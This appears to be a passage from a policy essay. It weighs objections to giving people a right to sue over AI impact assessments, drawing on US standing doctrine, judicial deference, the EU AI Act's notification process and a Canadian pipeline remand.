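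There are several objections, some of which Metcalf and colleagues raise themselves. A court case needs expert testimony. American judges decide whether to admit it partly by asking whether specialists generally accept the expert's method, and specialists still disagree about how to measure what algorithms do. Judges' decisions about which experts to admit have tended to favour companies. Liability can also discourage an organisation from looking for harm, since a written record that it knew of a danger will help anyone who sues. A duty to carry out assessments reduces the incentive to avoid looking but doesn't remove it.

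A right to sue over procedure doesn't remove the need for standing either. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a "bare procedural violation" alone is not enough for standing. An assessment law could therefore do much more for people who live along a shortcut than for passers-by. And since *Seven County*, a judge who does hear the case will accept more of the agency's choices than Metcalf and colleagues could have expected in 2022.

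The model also fits European law badly, because it depends on an official decision that opponents can challenge. A company can't build a pipeline across federal land until an agency approves it, but a council can switch on an AI system once it has notified the regulator of its FRIA, without waiting for an answer. With no approval to contest, opponents would have to sue the council over its own decision to use the system. Their country's law may allow such a suit, but the AI Act provides little basis for it.

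The small share of environmental justice claims suggests that the people who sue may not be the ones who suffer most. Residents along the shortcut could sue to keep every car on the main road, where the neighbours are poorer and have no lawyer. Metcalf and colleagues treat access to the courts as necessary but secondary. They also want the public to have a right to read assessments, researchers to have access to them, and standards bodies to listen to communities when deciding how developers should measure harm. These measures would help people who can't afford to sue and make it easier to tell which lawsuits deserve support.

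A right to sue would still be worth adding to the AI rules if it were narrow. Affected people, or an organisation that represents them, would have perhaps three months to ask a court whether the assessor had left out an identifiable group or failed to answer a specific objection. The judge would not decide whether the system was a good idea. The court would usually send back the faulty part, as the Canadian court did when it ordered the government to repeat only the last round of talks on the Trans Mountain pipeline. In the grandmother's case, the council would have to write a new page about children in its assessment and look again at the risks to them, while it went on paying everyone else's benefits.
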